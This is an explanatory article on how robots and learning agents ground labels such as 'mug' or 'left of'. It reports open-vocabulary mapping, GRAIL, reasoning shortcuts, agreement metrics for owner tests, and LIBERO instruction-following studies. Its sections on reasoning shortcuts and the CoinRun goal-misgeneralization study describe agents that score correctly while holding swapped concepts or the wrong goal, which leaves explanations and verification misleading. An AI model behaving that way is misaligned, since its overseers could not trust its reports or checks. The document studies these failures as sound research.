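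The prototype also had to interpret "left of the cabinet". It treated the side the user had aimed the laser at as the cabinet's front and worked out left, right and behind from that, so the meaning of "left" depended on where the user had stood during the tour. When ten users tried ten commands each, the robot interpreted 81 of the 100 as they expected. It interpreted all ten as expected for two users, and the lowest count for any user was six.

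### Labels from pretrained models

Most current systems for mapping a building take their labels from a vision-language model rather than from a tour. The model has learned from many captioned pictures to represent images and phrases so that the two can be compared directly. Roboticists call the resulting maps "open-vocabulary" because a user can search them with any phrase. *IRS* (2025) describes the usual structure, a graph in which each node is an object stored with such a representation and each edge is a relation between two objects.

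*OpenSplatGraph* (2026) uses three models to label its map. The first divides each camera image into segments. The second, a version of CLIP, turns each segment into a list of numbers that the system can compare with the list for a phrase. The third, a small language model called GPT-4o-mini, uses up to 30 selected images to propose relations, such as a cup being on a table, and the system keeps those that receive at least three votes.

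This largely solves the problem of missing labels. The robot has a usable guess about "trivet" on its first day, even if no one has shown it one. But the guess comes from how people captioned pictures elsewhere. If those pictures lead the model to mistake the measuring jug for a mug, the robot will shelve the jug with the mugs. Voting across images removes one-off errors, but not an error the model makes every time it sees the jug.

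Papers on these systems report other weaknesses. *OVI-MAP* (2026) notes that current vision-language models match images to text only loosely, which leads to ambiguous labels, and that an object's background can influence its label. Its method also does worse with small or visually complex objects because the first step, dividing up the image, is less reliable for them. According to *OVIP-SG* (2026), the well-known earlier systems ConceptFusion and ConceptGraphs still merge small objects. The ladle and the serving spoon in a kitchen drawer could therefore become a single entry in the map, and the robot could not tell them apart however a person worded the request.

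Researchers usually score these maps against labels that annotators gave to standard collections of scanned rooms. *OGScene3D* (2026) generates its own descriptions of objects, which often mean the same as the annotators' labels but use different words, so its evaluation used the language model Gemma to match the two sets before computing the scores. This is a sensible way to avoid marking "couch" wrong when the annotators wrote "sofa", but it also means that a language model decided which words count as equivalent. Even a perfect score would show only agreement with the annotators, who have never met the owner and can't know which mug the owner calls "my mug".

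### Learning "left of" from reward and a written definition

Relations such as "left of the ladder" are harder to teach by pointing, because they are not objects. Their meaning also changes with the setting. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three Atari games. In *Kangaroo*, the player climbs ladders between platforms to reach a child at the top, and "left of the ladder" is useful only when the player and the ladder are on the same platform. In *Seaquest*, a submarine rescues divers, and "left of the diver" applies at any depth. In *Skiing*, the player steers downhill through gates, each marked by a pair of flags, and the relation that matters is the player's position relative to the middle of the next gate.

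Programmers usually write a separate definition of "left of" for each game. GRAIL is a method for learning the definitions instead. It starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, which the system reads from the game's memory. A language model then writes rules that link relations to actions. In *Kangaroo*, for example, one rule is to go right if the player is left of a ladder. The rules name relations such as "left of" without defining them, so the agent has to learn when each relation holds.

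For each relation, GRAIL trains a small neural network, here called a truth function. Its input is the offset between two objects, as a fraction of the screen's width W and height H:

v(Δx, Δy), where Δx = (x₁ − x₂)/W and Δy = (y₁ − y₂)/H.

The output is a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If the player stands level with a ladder and a quarter of a screen to its left, the input is (−0.25, 0), and v for "left of" should be close to 1. Because the input is an offset, the output doesn't change when both objects move together.

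Training v for reward alone might not produce anything a person would recognise as "left of". GRAIL therefore asks a language model to write a short program, g, that gives its own general definition of the relation over the same offsets. During training, the system lays a grid of 49 by 49 offsets over the possible positions and compares v with g at all 2,401 points. The penalty at each point is

−[g · log v + (1 − g) · log(1 − v)].

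If g is 1 and v is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If v is 0.1, it is about 2.3. The alignment loss L_CA is the average penalty over all the grid points and relations. GRAIL adds it to the ordinary training loss, L_RL, which is lower when the agent earns more reward:

L = L_RL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_CA.

The coefficient c sets the weight of the language model's definition relative to reward. The other new factor reduces that weight during training, where t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and γ is a number from 0 to 1. With c = 0.3 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.3 at the start, 0.15 halfway through and zero at the end. The agent therefore starts with a general idea of "left", which experience in the game increasingly reshapes.

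Training has two stages. The agent first spends 10 million steps learning the truth functions in a simplified game without enemies, where only the rules choose its actions. The designers then freeze the truth functions, bring the enemies back and train a second neural network, which shares control with the rules, for another 60 million steps. They separated the stages because an agent can't learn which rules are useful until it has learned what their relations mean, and it learns what the relations mean only by using the rules.

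### What GRAIL learned

The average scores in the first stage, over three training runs, were as follows for two of the games.

| Source of the truth functions | *Kangaroo* | *Seaquest* |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GPT-4o's definitions, unchanged | 1,112 | 783 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet's definitions, unchanged | 910 | 559 |
| GRAIL with GPT-4o's definitions | 3,540 | 874 |
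| GRAIL with Claude 4 Sonnet's definitions | 3,625 | 981 |

In *Kangaroo*, neither reward nor a definition was enough alone, but together they nearly matched the experts' score. The *Seaquest* results support the method less. Reward alone came within about 3% of the experts' score and beat one of the two versions of GRAIL, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't tell which agents had learned an ordinary meaning of "left of". Results were mixed in *Skiing*, where less negative scores are better. Compared with using the definitions unchanged, GRAIL improved the score from −5,388 to −5,021 with Claude's definitions but worsened it slightly, from −5,171 to −5,253, with GPT-4o's.

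With the enemies back in the games, the agent with the highest score was not the one that reached the goal most often. In *Kangaroo*, GRAIL with Claude's definitions had the highest score of any agent, 8,155, but reached the child only 0.79 times per episode, against 3.48 for the agent with expert-written relations. In *Seaquest*, the agent with expert-written relations scored highest, at 4,706, but never completed a rescue of all the divers. Only GRAIL agents did, about once per episode with GPT-4o's definitions. Success on one measure of the task is therefore a poor guide to success on another, and whether an agent has learned what the labels mean is a further question.

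The truth functions are small enough to plot, and Shindo and colleagues drew them as heat maps over the screen. In *Kangaroo*, the learned "left of the ladder" mostly formed a band along the ladder's own platform, which neither language model's definition had managed. But some runs learned a "left of the ladder" that was also active beside an unrelated ladder on a different platform. Another relation, "on the ladder", gave higher values on the top platform even when the ladder was lower down, probably because reaching the top earns so much reward. Such errors typically appeared when c was too low, and some agents that made them still scored reasonably well.

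Raising c is only a partial solution. In *Kangaroo*, agents reached the child more often as their truth functions moved away from the language model's definitions. A growing L_CA can mean that the agent has learned to ignore ladders on other platforms or that it has started to confuse them, and L_CA alone isn't enough to tell which.

GRAIL also tries to match a language model's definition rather than a particular person's. In *Skiing*, the agent's "left of the flag" came to mean roughly "to the left of a flag that is still ahead", which is all it needs for steering. Someone watching might well say the skier is left of a flag while passing it. If that person used "left of the flag" in an instruction, the two could disagree about when to follow it. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that people could give better feedback on meanings but consider it too demanding for continual learning. Nobody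 would judge 2,401 positions for every relation, but a person could judge a few dozen near the edges of the heat map, which would at least test the agent against its own user.

### How a wrong meaning can give every right answer

Reward did offer some protection against swapped labels in *Kangaroo*. An agent that swapped "left of" and "right of" would follow the rule about going right when it was already to the right of the ladder, and would walk away from the ladder. Reward offers no such protection when two labels play the same part in a task. If an agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going through a door, it can swap the two names and still earn the full reward.

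Such an agent has learned a reasoning shortcut. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and the known remedies. Most of the research concerns systems in which a neural network predicts which concepts are present in an image and a fixed set of rules turns those predictions into an answer. Training usually checks only the final answer, because marking every concept in every image takes a lot of work.

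In their main example, a network takes images from a car's dashboard camera and reports whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. Under the rule, the car must stop if the network reports either. Pedestrian and red light can each be present or absent, which gives four possible situations. The network could report any of the four in each situation, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings from the truth to the report. The network can use any mapping that leads to the right action in all four cases.

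On an empty road with no red light, the car should go, and only one report makes it go. In the other three cases it should stop, and any of three reports makes it stop. So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings produce the correct action in every case. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts. Some swap pedestrians with red lights, and others merge the two by reporting a red light for either one.

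Now suppose training also includes emergencies, in which the car should go exactly when there is no pedestrian, whatever the lights show. Assume that the network recognises emergencies correctly and applies the same mapping in them as in normal scenes. The report must now preserve both whether the car would have any reason to stop in normal traffic and whether there is a pedestrian.

| True scene | Reports that work in normal scenes | Reports that work in both |
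|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light, pedestrian or both | Red light |
| Pedestrian only | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
| Both | Red light, pedestrian or both | Pedestrian or both |
| Number of mappings | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

All four remaining mappings label pedestrians correctly. They differ only in whether they also label a red light as present when there is a pedestrian, which never affects whether the car should stop.

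This result depends heavily on the assumption of a single mapping. If the network could change what it reported once it recognised an emergency, the normal scenes would still allow 27 mappings. In the emergency scenes, only the presence of a pedestrian would matter, so each of the four true combinations could be reported in two ways, giving 16 mappings. There would then be 27 × 16 = 432 ways to get every answer right.

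Marconato and colleagues give a general formula for the count. Write g for a true combination of concepts, α(g) for the combination the network reports, and β for the rule that turns a combination into an answer. Then

number of shortcuts = (number of mappings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in training) − 1.

The last term removes the intended mapping. The formula covers only mappings that always give the same report for the same true combination, but a network could also mix several such mappings, for example by giving each of two reports a probability of one half.

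More data of the same kind doesn't help, since the count of 27 already assumes that training covers all four combinations. If the only decision is whether to stop in a normal scene, all 27 mappings meet the standard of agreement for stated scenes and decisions. But a new decision can make a mapping unacceptable. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency and uses a network that confuses pedestrians with red lights. Given a pedestrian, the network labels it a red light and outputs "go".

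Shortcuts also undermine people's checks on a system. If the car stopped for a pedestrian, its explanation would cite a red light. An engineer might use the network's pedestrian report to prove mathematically that the car always stops for pedestrians, but the proof would only cover whatever the network labels a pedestrian. New labels can inherit the error too. If the car later learns to stop at stop signs, the network can label them "red light" along with everything else the car stops for.

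The pickaxe and the gem come from experiments with agents that learn from reward. According to Marconato and colleagues, an analysis of tasks commonly used in this area found an extremely high number of shortcuts. These shortcuts did no harm while an agent kept to one task, because the agent had swapped its concepts without merging any. The swaps can cause errors when the agent applies the concepts to new tasks.

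### When training on answers is enough

In some tasks, correct answers do guarantee correct meanings. The main theorem in Marconato and colleagues' review requires several things at once:

- The concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer.
- Each image has one correct set of concepts, and each set of concepts has one correct answer.
- The network can't reach full confidence in an answer by hedging between two sets of concepts that call for different answers.
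- The number of shortcuts, by the formula above, is zero.

Under these conditions, any network that fits the correct answers as well as possible, given unlimited data, must have learned the intended concepts for the combinations that occur in training. The driving task fails only the last condition, with 26 shortcuts in normal scenes and three after the emergencies.

Real training data is limited and networks make some mistakes, so a result for imperfect networks is also useful. It applies when one network reads several items separately, such as two handwritten digits, and training checks only an answer computed from them. It requires that if all the items had the same value, you could tell from the answer what that value was. Sums meet this condition, because two 3s make 6 and no other pair of equal digits does. A task that asks only whether two binary digits differ doesn't meet it, because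 the answer is "no" for both two 0s and two 1s. A network can therefore read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly.

When the error rate on answers is small, the error rate on individual items is then at most proportional to its kth root, where k is the number of items. With two digits, making 100 times fewer errors in the sums lowers the bound on misread digits only tenfold. So even where the meanings are recoverable, the answers can be nearly perfect while the concepts are noticeably worse.

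A designer can check for shortcuts before training if the rules and the possible combinations are known. Listing all the mappings quickly becomes impossible, because there are 256 for two yes-or-no concepts, almost 17 million for three and about 18 billion billion for four. A tool called countrss translates the conditions into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. It assumes that the network processes each object separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

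### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, in which people mark the concepts as well as the answers. In the driving example, the network can give any of three reports for each of the three kinds of scene that call for stopping, which makes 27 possible mappings. Marking scenes of one kind reduces these to nine, marking a second kind leaves three, and marking the third leaves only the intended one. But in the worst case people have to mark every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Vision-language models could do the marking with little human effort, though they still misidentify some basic visual concepts, and the network would learn those mistakes.

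Prototypes require less work. Someone chooses a few marked examples of each concept, and the network labels new images by how close they are to the average of those examples in its internal representation. If the concepts form separate clusters there, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept supervision would. An owner could teach "mug" this way with a handful of mugs, including the ones without handles. The method works less well for concepts that have no typical appearance.

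Another approach is to train on several tasks that use the same concepts, as the emergencies did for the car, but the choice of tasks matters. Suppose a network has to learn digits from only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding a second task, judging whether the first digit is greater than the second, rules out that mapping, but the network could still read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

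Asking for the product instead of the sum, as Marconato and colleagues suggest, does not rule out swaps. They state that only the intended mapping then gives the right answers, but a network that reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 still gets a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Asking for the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the intended mapping. Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would also do this, and are probably easier to collect than answers to two new tasks.

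Designers can also restrict what the network can learn. Suppose one part of the car's network received only the people in the image and another received only the traffic lights. Both parts would have to report nothing on an empty road with no red light, and each would have to respond when its own object was the only reason to stop. Only one of the 27 mappings meets those requirements. Separating the objects is difficult, though, because software that finds people and traffic lights in real images makes its own errors.

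Another restriction requires the network to reconstruct the original image from its concepts. This prevents it from merging a 3 and a 5 into one concept, because that concept wouldn't specify which digit to draw, but the network can still swap the two. A person can fix a pure swap by comparing the network's concepts with marked examples and renaming the concepts, but renaming can't separate concepts that have been merged.

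Marconato and colleagues tested whether each remedy prevented all shortcuts, using sums of handwritten digits, two sets of artificial images of shapes (Kandinsky and Clevr), and real dashboard images.

| Remedy | Human effort | Digit sums | Kandinsky | Clevr | Dashboard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Many marked examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prototypes | A few marked examples per concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
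| Several tasks | Correct answers for each task | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Reconstruction | None, but a larger network | Yes | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Separate processing | None if the objects are already separate | Untested | No | Untested | Untested |

None of the remedies has prevented every shortcut on the dashboard images, the closest of these tests to a robot's surroundings. The results don't rule out partial success, since a method that removes most shortcuts can still get a "no". But they are a reason not to assume that a method that works on digits will work in a kitchen.

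When some shortcuts are unavoidable, it still helps to know which concepts they affect. A single network's confidence is a poor guide, because it is usually very high even for concepts the network has learned wrongly. A method called bears trains several networks on the same task, encouraging them to assign different meanings to their concepts while still giving the right answers, and then averages their concept predictions. The predictions agree when the task allows only one meaning for a concept, but tend to differ when it allows several, which makes the average uncertain.

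In normal driving scenes where only a pedestrian is present, 18 of the 27 possible mappings report a pedestrian and 18 report a red light. A group of networks that covered all 27 would therefore disagree about both. Adding emergencies to the training data leaves four mappings, all of which would report the pedestrian and two of which would also report a red light. The designers would then need to mark only the traffic lights in scenes with pedestrians. In experiments, choosing what to mark in this way required fewer marked concepts than standard methods for selecting examples.

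This requires training several networks, although groups of five to ten were enough in practice. Disagreement between them is good evidence that the task allows more than one meaning. Agreement is weaker evidence that it allows only one, because networks with similar designs and the same training data can all learn the same shortcut.

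## Testing the labels from the agent's behaviour

An owner can check a robot's labels without knowing how the robot works inside, by comparing the things the two of them pick out for each label. The owner first lists the labels that matter, beginning with those where a mistake would be hard to undo.

The owner then draws test items from the scenes the agreement is meant to cover. A random sample gives an estimate of how often the person and the agent will disagree. Items chosen because they look tricky are better for finding disagreements, but they don't show how common those disagreements are, so the two sets need separate scores.

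Next, the owner and the robot answer separately. A robot that hears the owner's answer first can repeat it, and an owner who watches the robot reach for the measuring jug may start to wonder whether it is a mug. The owner should also answer some items twice, a few days apart. If the owner's answers change for one object in ten, nobody can expect the robot to match them on more than nine in ten.

There are several ways to answer, and they expose different mismatches.

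| Way of answering | What the robot does | Mismatches it exposes best |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Hears "mug" and picks out everything the word covers | Missing label, wrong scope |
| Naming | Sees an object and gives its label | Swapped, merged |
| Sorting | Groups objects without using any labels | Split |
| Acting | Carries out "put my mug on the shelf" | Wrong instance |

The robot that treats folded and hanging tea towels as separate categories would name both correctly but sort them into different piles. A robot's actions come closest to what the owner cares about, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a clumsy gripper can fail even when the robot has identified the right object.

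### Scoring the overlap

For "mug", the answers about the 20 kitchen objects fall into four groups.

| | Robot: mug | Robot: not a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Owner: mug | 4 | 2 |
| Owner: not a mug | 1 | 13 |

Raw agreement is the share of objects on which the two give the same answer:

(4 + 13) / 20 = 0.85, or 85%.

This score is misleading for a rare label, because most of the agreement is about objects that are obviously not mugs. A robot that never applied the label "mug" would agree with the owner on 14 of the 20 objects, or 70%. If the test covered 200 objects from the whole house and still included only six mugs, the same robot would score 97%.

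Intersection over union leaves out the objects that neither party calls a mug. It divides the number of objects that both call mugs by the number that at least one of them does:

4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

Cohen's kappa keeps all the objects but corrects for agreement by chance. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement to expect if each party used the label as often as it does now but chose the objects at random. Then

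κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

The owner labels 6 of the 20 objects "mug" and the robot labels 5, so both would say "mug" by chance with probability 6/20 × 5/20 = 0.075. Both would say "not a mug" with probability 14/20 × 15/20 = 0.525. Adding these gives p_e = 0.6, so κ = (0.85 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

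Suppose the larger test adds 180 objects that the owner and the robot both recognise as something other than a mug.

| Robot and test | Raw agreement | Intersection over union | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot, 20 objects | 85% | 0.57 | 0.625 |
| Kitchen robot, 200 objects | 98.5% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robot that never says "mug", 20 objects | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Robot that never says "mug", 200 objects | 97% | 0 | 0 |

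The kitchen robot makes the same three mistakes in both tests, yet its kappa rises along with its raw agreement. Intersection over union is therefore safer for a rare label when the tester can add any number of easy items. It still gives a missed mug and a wrongly included jug the same weight, so the owner should keep the four counts as well.

With several labels, this kind of table is called a confusion matrix, and its pattern shows whether two labels have been swapped or merged. Suppose the owner shows the robot each of four things 20 times, and the robot names them as follows.

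| Owner's label | "Salt" | "Sugar" | "Ladle" | "Serving spoon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sugar | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladle | 0 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Serving spoon | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot never names the salt or the sugar correctly, so those two labels have a kappa of −1. Its answers are perfectly consistent, however, which indicates that it has swapped the labels. It scores much better on the utensils, naming them correctly 21 times out of 40, but it gives almost the same answers for the ladle as for the serving spoon. This suggests that it has merged the two into one category, which renaming can't repair.

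### How many items are enough

If the robot's true error rate is p, the probability that it answers n randomly drawn items without error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 5% and n = 60, that is about 4.6%, so 60 correct answers in a row rule out error rates above about 5% with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out error rates above 1% takes about 300 correct answers in a row. The items also have to be independent draws from the scenes that matter, since sixty photographs of one mug count as little more than one item.

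The same reasoning applies to failures. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, gives a range beside each score. One model failed every attempt to put a tea box on a stand, and the range for its 0% score goes up to 3.7%, which is what a standard formula gives for 100 attempts. Two other models scored 61% and 67% at placing one object to the left of another, but their ranges, 51–70% and 57–75%, overlap so much that the difference is weak evidence that one model is better.

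Random sampling works poorly when the scenes that matter are rare. Suppose the owner applies a label to things people drink from, the robot applies it to things with handles, and only 2% of ordinary scenes contain an object they would label differently. Sixty random scenes would include 1.2 such scenes on average, with a 30% chance of including none. Finding 60 such scenes would take about 3,000 random ones. It takes much less work to build contrast scenes on purpose, for example by putting a mug without a handle next to the measuring jug.

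*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires each such scene to offer at least two things the robot could plausibly do, only one of which fits the instruction. To test an attribute such as colour, it uses three objects of the same kind, so recognising the kind isn't enough. *CogACT2* (2026) describes a stricter design in which all the episodes in a group start from exactly the same camera image and robot position. Only the instruction changes, and the target in one episode becomes a distractor in another. A robot that ignores the instruction will behave the same way in every episode of the group.

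A poor score on contrast scenes doesn't measure how often a robot will make mistakes in everyday use. A robot that fails all of them but makes no other mistakes would still be right in 98% of ordinary scenes. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of its mistakes in the other 2%.

### The moved coin

The best-known demonstration of the need for contrast scenes uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. Only touching the coin earned a reward, which was 10. The levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore called for the same actions,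 so none of the levels was a contrast scene for those two goals.

The researchers then moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

An agent running right will bump into many coins by accident, so how often it misses the coin is hard to interpret on its own. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it. Their agents missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when the coin had never moved in training. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, gives figures for this comparison. Its standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline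 agent. The first figure alone could mislead, because the agent ran on past the coin rather than going for it. Its lead of 3.63 percentage points may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solved the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly increased the share of runs that ended at the coin, and further randomisation helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find coins anywhere. But the amount of variation needed differs between tasks. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed within a region at the top right corner of a maze, and the agents still headed for the corner unless that region was quite large.

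Further contrast scenes narrowed down what the agents had learned. An agent that runs to the end of a level might be aiming for the wall there, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. In another maze, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

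These agents never received any words. "Coin" was the researchers' label for the agents' goal, and the training scores were consistent with it.

### Whether robots use the name of the object

A tester can check labels more directly with a robot that takes instructions, by changing a word and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes. Many current robots use a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A typical task in the Object suite is to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket.

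Two papers from 2025 showed that high scores on the LIBERO benchmark prove little. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models that had scored above 90% on altered versions of the scenes. When alphabet soup replaced the salad dressing, a model told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup. When the dressing was removed and nothing replaced it, the gripper closed on empty space. When the instruction was changed to "xxx", the model still fetched the dressing. The paper's headline result, a fall to 0%, doesn't apply to every model. After the objects were moved in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, but the newer π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time.

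In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded the instructions for ten models without changing the tasks. Success fell by an average of 25 percentage points, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of change. This relatively small drop is weak evidence that the models understood language, because one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, scored almost the same in the Object suite when its instructions were blank. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero.

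Newer models have beaten the 2025 scores. The best of the ten models tested then succeeded with 83.6% of the reworded instructions. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on reworded instructions and 87.8% across all seven kinds of change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% and 80.0% on the same two measures for another model, but cautions that such results don't demonstrate an understanding of all language variations. That caution is justified because rewording an instruction doesn't change what the arm should do, so a model that ignored the words altogether would also pass.

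Removing the instructions is a more revealing test. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, found that without any instruction OpenVLA-OFT still completed 69.1% of LIBERO tasks, π0.5 completed 51.7% and π0 completed 18.5%. OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2% in the Object suite, where the task can be inferred from the scene, but only 10.0% in the Goal suite, where every task starts from the same scene. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a modified π0 given only a generic command such as "do something" showed a similar split, scoring 96.2% in the Object suite and 5.4% in the Goal suite. Repetitive training instructions are a likely explanation, since *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit in which fewer than 2% of the instructions in robot training datasets were linguistically unique.

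The strongest of these tests keeps the scene the same but changes the instruction to name a different object in it. Fang and colleagues did this with new tasks in LIBERO scenes and counted how often the gripper touched the named object. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted committed approaches instead and also tested real robots. Two of the four models it tested, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict how a scene will change. All four had succeeded at least 98% of the time in the Object suite with the original instructions.

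| Test | Model | Named object | Object from the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, simulation | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% |
| | π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% |
| | π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, real robots | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
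| | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Touching is a lenient measure, since an arm can touch both objects in one attempt. In one of Fang and colleagues' suites, π0's rates of touching the two objects add up to 108%. Completing the task is much harder, and π0.5 did so in only 13.2% of their new tasks. Removing the original task's object from the scene, which they tried in one suite, raised the three models' average rate of touching the named object from 39.0% to 64.4%. The models could therefore often find the named object, but a more familiar one drew them away from it.

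The instructions affected the robots' behaviour, even though they seldom determined which object the arm reached for. When Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences, success in the Goal suite fell from 97–98% to between 4% and 12%.

### Names that stand for places

A robot that goes to the wrong object might be responding to the scene instead of the name, or it might be misreading the name. To separate these possibilities, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, changed five LIBERO tasks in two ways. One change kept the request but swapped the positions of the named object and another object. Five of six models then closed the gripper almost exclusively where the named object had stood in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

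That result fits both explanations, so Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the same place as before, so they were following the scene. The three π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had stood in its own training task. A name such as "butter" did affect where these models went, but they associated it more reliably with a spot on the table than with the butter.

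Jiang and colleagues' results suggest instead that π0.5 follows the scene, since it mostly went for the original target. The two teams used different combinations of scenes and requests, which may explain the difference. If the original target is now where the requested object was in training, both explanations predict the same movement. The teams agree that π0.5 seldom goes to the named object when the name and the training layout conflict.

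These failures could reflect LIBERO's training data, in which the scene usually reveals the task. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this by training nine models on scenes that each allowed several tasks. The conditional entropy of the task given the starting scene was 3.78 bits (about 14 equally likely tasks), compared with 0.88 bits (about two) for LIBERO. They also scored intent (whether the robot attempted the right thing) separately from execution.

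The ambiguous training made π0.5 use the instructions. In scenes testing spatial relations, its intent score was 99.1% with an instruction and 16.0% without one. But when objects swapped places and the instruction stayed the same, its score fell to 45.5%, and π0's fell from 98.2% to 0.5% or less. Training that requires a model to use the instructions is therefore not enough to teach it which objects the words refer to. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of a newer model, π0.7, report better instruction following with more diverse training data, but none of the tests described here included π0.7.

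A label can also describe how the robot should do something, and then the final scene may look the same however the robot understood the label. *RoboInF* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave different instructions from the same starting state and recorded the whole movement. When π0.5 had to carry an object past a divider, it reached the destination every time but met all the conditions in the instruction, such as the route, in only 45.6% of attempts. Across eight tasks, it achieved the final result in 79.3% of attempts and followed the full instruction in 52.4%. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the arm through ready-made skills without training on these tasks, scored 28.9% and 17.6% on the same two measures.

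### Failing to understand and failing to act

If the owner asks for the mug and the robot comes back with nothing, the robot may have misunderstood "mug" or its grip may have slipped. Scoring each stage of the task separately helps distinguish these failures. Zhao and colleagues award half a point for reaching the named object and half for lifting it. They found that GR00T N1.7 reached the right object relatively often but rarely lifted it, which suggests a problem with control rather than with the label. The two scores have to stay separate, though, because a robot that always reaches the object but never lifts it gets the same total as one that completes both stages half the time and neither the rest of the time.

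Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, use what the robot does when it fails. Each of their scenes contains several tasks the robot could carry out, and they calculate

language-following rate = correct task / (correct task + other task),

where each term is the share of attempts in which the robot completed that kind of task. For a single-armed robot running π0.5, the rate was 87.6% on the kinds of task it had trained on and 44.1% with categories of object that were new to it. Its success rate fell from 62.8% to 26.4%. With new categories, these figures imply that the robot completed the correct task in about 26% of attempts, a different task in about 34% and no task in about 40%. The attempts that ended with a different task point to the label, since the robot was evidently able to pick things up and put them down. The 40% could be failures of understanding, of movement or of both.

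A general-purpose language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, showed the opposite pattern on a two-armed robot. With no training on these tasks, it succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at the familiar kinds of task, compared with 68.7% for π0.5. With the new categories, it succeeded in 52.4%, compared with 26.1% for the best trained model. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1-Sol had ten attempts at each task instead of 50. Its score also depends on the mix of tasks, since it was much better at picking and placing objects than at passing them between the arms. Even so, the results suggest that a model can identify what many unfamiliar names refer to and still be poor at moving the objects.

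The owner can often narrow down a failure by testing the same label in more than one way. If the robot points to the right six mugs but keeps bringing the jug, its label "mug" is probably correct and the error occurs between the label and the action. If it also points to the jug, the label needs correcting. The owner could also question the robot, though it can describe a mug correctly and still reach for the jug.

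### Readings that no test has separated

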